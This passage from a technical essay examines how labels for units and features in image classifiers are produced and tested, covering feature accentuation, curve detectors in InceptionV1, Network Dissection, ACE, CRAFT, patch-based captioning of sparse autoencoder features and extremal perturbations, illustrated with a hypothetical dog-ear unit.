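If we begin with a photograph of an ear on a cushion instead of noise, we can watch whether the optimisation paints a dog around it. The risk is that the program changes the whole photograph beyond recognition or, if we force it to stay close to the original pixels, makes changes too faint to notice. *Feature Accentuation* avoids both by comparing the images inside the network:

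score = activation of the unit − λ · (distance between the new image and the photograph in an earlier layer)

When λ is zero, the image ends up very different from the photograph, and when λ is very high, it barely changes. Comparing early layers restricts the changes to the important regions, while comparing very late layers lets new objects appear all over the picture.

The program's changes to a photograph raise the unit's activation, but the original photograph may not have contained the feature. *Feature Accentuation* demonstrates this with a picture of an iguana, which changed considerably when the program raised the score for "school bus", the class that the iguana suppressed most, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in it. If a photograph already contains everything the unit responds to, the program has little left to change, so a dog that stays the same may be either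 irrelevant to the unit or already ideal. The paper proposes showing the changes only where an attribution map, scaled across many photographs, shows that the original picture activated the feature.

The paper also tests whether the network processes such images naturally, by comparing hidden-layer activations for different images of the same class. Ordinary visualisations produced activations unlike those of photographs, while accentuated photographs produced similar ones. On average, the accentuated images were even closer to the photographs than the photographs were to one another. This may be because the program strengthens what is typical of the class, and a typical image resembles the others more than unusual images resemble each other. The test gives us more reason to trust these images than those that start from noise, but it concerns class outputs, and natural activations can still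 include unnecessary context.

In *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features*, Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021) try to preserve a channel's activation map from the original photograph rather than increase its activation. At the same time, they reduce the activity of all other channels in the layer and remove as much of the image as they can. For one first-layer channel, only the green content of a multicoloured picture remained, so the channel apparently responded to green and not to the other colours in the same region.

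This direction is more useful for our purposes. If the dog disappears and the ear unit's map stays the same, the unit didn't need a recognisable dog in that picture. But the program can alter every pixel, so it could replace the dog with a faint pattern that has the same effect on the unit. The altered image is also unnatural, which raises the same doubts as a mask. We could guard against both problems by pasting the remaining ear into ordinary photographs.

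### Can people use the pictures to predict a unit's response?

A person who understands what makes a unit fire should be able to predict how covering part of an image will change the unit's activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested this with 50 online participants in each of five groups. It used 18 channels of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), chosen at random from two branches in each of nine layers. Each channel's activation was its average over all positions.

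For each trial, the experimenters made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit. They placed the square patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw both copies next to nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy that they thought activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

| Reference images or rule | Correct, per cent |
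|---|---|
| No reference images | 60 ± 3 |
| Optimised images | 67 ± 4 |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66 to 67 |
| Rule: choose the copy with more of the main object visible | 63 ± 1 |
| Rule: choose the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area | 63 |

The ranges for the participants are plus or minus two standard errors. All four kinds of reference image helped, with no significant differences between them. With optimised images, accuracy was only 7 points higher than with no references, and about 4 points higher than that of a rule that uses no information about the unit. An earlier experiment by the same group used a different task, in which participants chose which of two separate photographs activated a unit more. Reference photographs helped more than optimised images in that task, and the online participants repeated that result.

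These results therefore don't support the claim that optimised images give people a better causal understanding than photographs. But the task may have left little room for any reference images to help more. The blurred photographs showed directly which patch mattered, yet they helped no more than the others. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two patches differed more in their effect on the activation, and it varied widely between units. Some units were easy, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but for most, accuracy was close to chance or just above it.

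The task also doesn't test whether people picked the right name for a unit. Suppose one patch covers a dog's head and the other covers the lawn. Someone who believes the unit detects ears and someone who believes it detects dogs will both choose the copy with the covered lawn. Only pictures on which the two would answer differently, such as those in the two-by-two test, would show whether the visualisation had helped. The patch also has a fixed size and shape, so it often can't cover an ear without covering much of the head.

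### How curve detectors earned their name

For a few units, the evidence goes much further than visualisations. Ten units in a fairly early layer of InceptionV1 seem to respond to curves, each in a different orientation. Images optimised to activate these units show curves, even when the program has to produce several different images. The photographs that most activate one of the units include many clocks, so someone who saw only those photographs could reasonably guess that it detects clocks.

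Researchers separated the effect of a curve from that of the clock around it by drawing curves alone. A curve is much easier to isolate cleanly than a dog's ear. They varied the direction and radius of the curves and recorded the unit's activation. Some drawings raised it to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour and brightness made little difference.

Plotting a unit's activation against the direction of the curve gives a tuning curve. Each unit responded most to one direction and less as the curve rotated away from it, and where one unit's response faded, another's began. The units responded more weakly to drawings of angles, but their responses grew as the researchers rounded the corner. A unit that responded to clocks or to any bent line wouldn't show this pattern.

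Drawings can't establish how a unit behaves on photographs, so one researcher hand-sorted over 800 photographs, drawn from all levels of a single unit's activation, without seeing the activations. Photographs that activated the unit strongly nearly always contained a suitable curve. The weak activations were less clear, and most photographs labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all, perhaps partly because of labelling errors. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total when each level was weighted by its contribution to the unit's average activation. The name "curve detector" fits the strong responses well, but curves don't account for a good part of the unit's overall activation.

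Context is a problem even for these units, whose optimised pictures show short lines sticking out from the curve at right angles. The lines might reflect the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces in the training photographs, help the unit to detect fur, or be a side effect of how the network computes curves. The researchers did not clearly favour any of these explanations.

The drawings also worked less well one layer later. A unit there seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, the unit fired for the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, so a name based on rims seemed to fit better.

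## How far can labels made from image patches be trusted?

Few units have been studied as closely as the curve detectors. A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features per layer, so researchers need quick labels, and most of these start from small areas of images. Some methods run the whole photograph through the network and then look at the area where the unit was active. Others give the network only a piece of the photograph. Either way, the labeller (a person, a program or a language model) may have more or less context than the network had, which can lead to a wrong label.

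### Matching active areas to outlined objects

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human labeller with a program. It uses Broden, a collection of pictures in which people have marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit, the program does the following:

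1. It runs every whole picture through the network and records the unit's activation map.
2. It finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the collection.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the picture and keeps the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, it adds up the areas over all pictures that have labels of the same type, and computes:

   overlap = (pixels that are active and labelled) / (pixels that are active, labelled or both)

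5. It gives the unit the concept with the highest overlap, provided that this is above 0.04.

Suppose the active areas of our dog-ear unit add up to 40,000 pixels:

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Active and labelled | Active, labelled or both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 0.40 |
| Dog | 500,000 | 38,000 | 502,000 | 0.08 |
| Grass | 900,000 | 2,000 | 938,000 | 0.002 |

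The unit gets the label "ear", although only half of its active area lies on ears and 95 per cent lies on dogs. The formula favours concepts that cover about as much area as the unit's activity. Even if every active pixel lay on a dog, the overlap with "dog" would be only 40,000/500,000 = 0.08. A unit that responds to dogs, but most strongly over the ears, would therefore get the wrong label.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two areas of equal size reach it if they share about 8 per cent of their pixels. Some leniency makes sense because neighbouring positions in VGG-16's last convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart, so the enlarged map can trace a 40-pixel ear only roughly. Bau and colleagues also tested whether arbitrary combinations of channels would match as many concepts as the individual channels do. They replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random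 mixtures that preserve all the information in the layer, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent.

In another test, paid raters saw 15 images per unit with the most active areas highlighted, and judged whether a label described most of those areas. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, they accepted 71 per cent of the program's labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent. The program did worse there because Broden has too few colours and textures to describe what most of those units respond to. The test covered only units for which raters had already accepted a human label, 194 of the 256 in the last layer.

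In Network Dissection, the network processes the whole picture, but the program compares only where a feature fires with where each labeled concept appears. A non-local feature can fire on the lawn because of an ear elsewhere in the picture, and the program will then label it "grass".

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba used the same method to follow units during training. When they trained a scene network further on ImageNet, units that had matched other concepts came to match dog ears and dog heads. This is plausible, since many ImageNet classes are dog breeds. But the overlap can't show whether these units respond to ears or to certain breeds.

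They also describe a picture of gardening that a classifier labelled "cutting vegetables". A unit with the label "table" was active on the ground, and they conclude that it mistook the ground for a table. But the unit may respond to any flat surface that someone is working on, in which case it made no mistake and the label is too narrow. If we trust a label too much, we can mistake evidence against it for an error by the network.

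### Giving the network a segment on grey

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cut the pictures before the network processes them. Their method, ACE, looks for concepts that matter to a class rather than for names of single units, but people still have to interpret these concepts from pieces of images. It works as follows:

1. Take 50 photographs of one class and divide each into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar neighbouring pixels.
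2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the empty areas with grey, and record the activations in a late layer of Inception-V3.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with similar activations. Keep the 40 most central segments of each, and discard clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs.
4. Score each cluster by the share of the class's images for which the class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards those of the cluster.

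The network receives only the dog's ear on a grey background. But when Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe clusters of segments, they showed each segment with the photograph it came from. Someone who sees the whole dog may well write "dog ear", a label that includes context the network never had.

The participants preferred ACE's clusters to random segments in 95.6 per cent of cases, so the clusters have recognisable themes. They agreed less on what the themes were, with an average of 56 per cent giving the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Looking at the segments didn't settle whether the label should name the whole or a part, which is also the problem with the dog-ear unit.

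For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training pictures they looked through. The network plausibly learned to use them, but "basketball jersey" may be too narrow a name. Football shirts might produce the same activations, and ACE wouldn't reveal this because all of its segments come from basketball pictures.

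Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether a class's concepts are enough for the network to recognise it by placing examples of the four most important ones at random on a blank image. The network named the right class for more than 80 per cent of these images in 20 of the 100 classes, and for more than 40 per cent in over half of the classes. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The segments contain strong evidence of the class even without their usual arrangement, but the test doesn't show that people named them correctly. ACE also found three separate clusters of ocean surface (wavy, calm and shiny), and Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network distinguishes them or the method split one concept into three.

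The fill around each segment is another problem. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) criticizes ACE for choosing segments without regard to the network, then resizing and padding them. A segment's outline often follows the object, so grey padding around an ear would show the ear's shape, as the mask around the sunglasses did in an earlier section. Two segments could end up in the same cluster partly because their outlines are similar.

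### Giving the network a crop

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) avoid the fill in *CRAFT* by enlarging rectangular crops to the full input size. They argue that modern networks can handle crops because they are trained on crops. This argument is good for crops as large as those in training, but weaker for a crop that contains little more than an ear.

CRAFT averages each channel over the crop and then describes the result as a sum of a few concepts:

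activations ≈ u₁ × concept 1 + u₂ × concept 2 + …

None of the numbers may be negative, so concepts can only add to each other. For example, in a layer with two channels, the "ear" concept might be (2, 1) and the "grass" concept (0, 3). A crop with activations (6, 3) would then contain 3 units of "ear" and no "grass", and one with activations (2, 7) would contain 1 unit of "ear" and 2 of "grass". People name each concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

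In CRAFT, the network and the labeller have the same context, which avoids the mismatch in ACE. But the label may not apply to whole photographs. If a unit fires only for an ear on a dog, it won't respond to a crop of the ear alone, and CRAFT may find no concept that represents the combination. When CRAFT is later applied to a whole photograph, it can describe the unit's response only with concepts learned from crops.

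In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT traced this to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", and ski pants are common in pictures of people clearing snow. The explanation is plausible, but the crops used to name the "ski pants" concept all came from pictures that the network had labelled "shovel", so someone looking at them couldn't tell whether the concept also covers other thick trousers.

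Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. The table gives people's accuracy divided by that of people who had no explanations:

| Task | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT, with maps of where each concept occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaf | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

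CRAFT did better than ACE in all three tasks, but the two methods also differ in how they group activations and choose important concepts, so we can't attribute the improvement to the crops alone. Maps showing where the concepts appear in the whole photograph helped further with huskies and wolves, but not with foxes. For foxes, people did worse with any of these explanations than without one.

Researchers still use crops in this way. *FACE* (2025) slides a 64-pixel window over each image and feeds each crop to the network. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each crop would contain about 8 per cent of the picture. FACE uses only pictures that the network classified correctly. Fel and colleagues had warned that this choice can hide a network's biases and failures.

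### Labelling the strongest patches

With sparse autoencoders, the network usually processes the whole photograph, and the labeller then looks at the places where a feature was strongest. Varma and colleagues used captions from Gemma 3, a language model that received only the nine strongest patches for each feature. If the input is 224 pixels wide, each patch covers 1/256 of it. Only the network could draw on the rest of the image, so a feature that fires on a patch of bare floor because there are spilled pills elsewhere in the image would get a caption about the floor.

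Captions for register features are even less direct, because a register has no patch of its own. Varma and colleagues checked their captions by comparing the features with text in CLIP's representation space, and found a similar division between objects and textures. This makes it less likely that the division is an artifact of Gemma 3's captions. But the comparison only measures which concepts the features resemble, and doesn't test what makes them fire.

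*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used human annotators, who saw whole photographs, the strongest patches and the names of the classes that activated each feature most. This gave the annotators much more of the context that the network had. But the class names could introduce a different error. For example, if a feature responds to the ears of any animal but most strongly to those of Labradors, an annotator who reads "Labrador retriever" next to the patches may label the feature "dog ear".

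In the study, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field also rated features and ordinary neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret. These ratings measure whether people can see a pattern in the patches, but people can see a clear pattern and still be wrong about what the feature detects.

### When patches are the better choice

Patches have advantages, especially in early layers. One feature in the same study responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner falls inside a single patch. Someone who saw only the whole photograph would be unlikely to find the corner. Another feature, several layers later, responds to the foreheads of various animals. Someone looking at whole photographs might label it "animal", but the patches show that it responds to the forehead.

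Crops can also separate things that always occur together. Suppose every whole photograph of a dog contains both an ear and a snout. The activations for the two then rise and fall together, and a method that looks for concepts in whole photographs has no reason to separate them. Among crops, some contain only the ear and others only the snout:

| Input | Ear | Snout |
|---|---|---|
| Any whole photograph | 1 | 1 |
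| Crop of the ear | 1 | 0 |
| Crop of the snout | 0 | 1 |

Image patches are useful for finding candidate concepts, but the labels still need to be tested on whole photographs. Putting an animal's ear and snout in separate patches, for example, removes any response that depends on both.

### Searching for the region that excites a unit

Instead of looking at where a unit fires, we can search for the part of the image that makes it fire. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, look for the region of a fixed size that gives the strongest response when the rest of the image is blurry:

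mₐ = argmax Φ(m ⊗ x)

Here x is the photograph, m is a smooth mask that keeps a fraction a of the photograph's area, m ⊗ x is the photograph with only that area sharp, and Φ is the response. The method repeats the search for areas from 5 to 80 per cent of the image, then chooses the smallest area that produces a response at least as strong as the original photograph does. The result is called an extremal perturbation.

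The program starts with the whole image visible and changes the mask in small steps, with values between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (sharp). To keep the area fixed, it sorts the values and penalises their squared distance from a perfect mask of that size. Take a mask of five pixels, two of which should stay visible. If its sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the program compares them with 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1:

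penalty = 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.19

Suppose the full photograph gives our dog-ear unit an activation of 9. If the best 5 per cent of the image shows only an ear and also gives 9, the ear is enough when the rest of the dog is blurry. If the activation reaches 9 only at 20 per cent, with a snout and an eye included, the unit probably depends on more than the ear. If a feature fires on the lawn because of an ear, the search could find the ear rather than the grass.

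A small region that is enough to produce the response may not be the only one. If either of the dog's ears would be enough, the search may show just one. Fong and colleagues therefore also describe the reverse search, which looks for the region that lowers the response most when blurred. In their porcupine example, the best 15 per cent of the picture gave a higher class score than the whole picture. Blurring the most important 20 per cent lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

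A small region can produce a stronger response than the whole photograph, which is also a reason for caution. As with optimised images, the search may find a combination that the network responds to unusually strongly. The unit may also still use the blurry dog outside the region. The definition covers both hidden activations and class scores, but the tests of image masks used class scores, so it is unclear how well the search works for hidden units.

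### Testing a label by intervention

We can test a label by using it to predict how a unit will respond to a change. The residual replacement study did this for features its annotators had identified as curve detectors. The researchers drew curves at many angles, and each feature in the second layer responded to a particular angle, much like the curve units in InceptionV1. Every patch of the test images contained a curve, so the test supports the label but doesn't show how a feature responds to a curve in other surroundings.

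The study also tested labels for features that respond to things that often appear with an object. In ImageNet, freight cars often have graffiti on them, and the researchers found a feature labelled "graffiti" that contributed to the "freight car" score. They chose one such feature for each of seven classes, including bird feeders for hummingbirds and tennis courts or players for rackets, and switched it off. The share of comparisons in which a picture of the class scored higher than a picture of only the associated thing rose from 85.4 to 90.4 per cent on average, while accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed (84.9 to 84.8 per cent).

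This improvement is good evidence that the features affect classification in the way their labels suggest, but weaker evidence about what makes them fire. A feature that detects any painted lettering, or graffiti only on trains, could produce the same improvement.

These labels came from people, and similar tests of automatic captions still seem rare. Varma and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Ferrando and colleagues that adds a single feature to a network's activations and has a language model describe the result. This method doesn't rely on the strongest patches, but it describes the feature's effect on later layers instead of what activates it. If ears activate a feature and the feature leads later layers towards "dog", the description may be "dog" even though the feature detects ears.

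To test a caption as a claim about the cause, we have to change the image. Which change we need depends on the claim:

| Claim about the unit | Check | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| It fires on ears in ordinary photographs | Response in place | Activation on ears and on everything else, including ears that leave the unit silent |
| Nothing outside this area affects it | Cropped at original scale | Maximum activation in the photograph and in a crop that starts on the layer's grid |
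| It responds to ears of any size | Cropped and resized | Maximum activation for the same crop at several sizes |
| An ear is enough without the rest of the dog | Masked with several fills | An ear and plain fur under the same mask |
| It responds to ears whatever they are attached to | Moved to another scene | Patches of ear and of fur, pasted onto dogs, cushions and other backgrounds |
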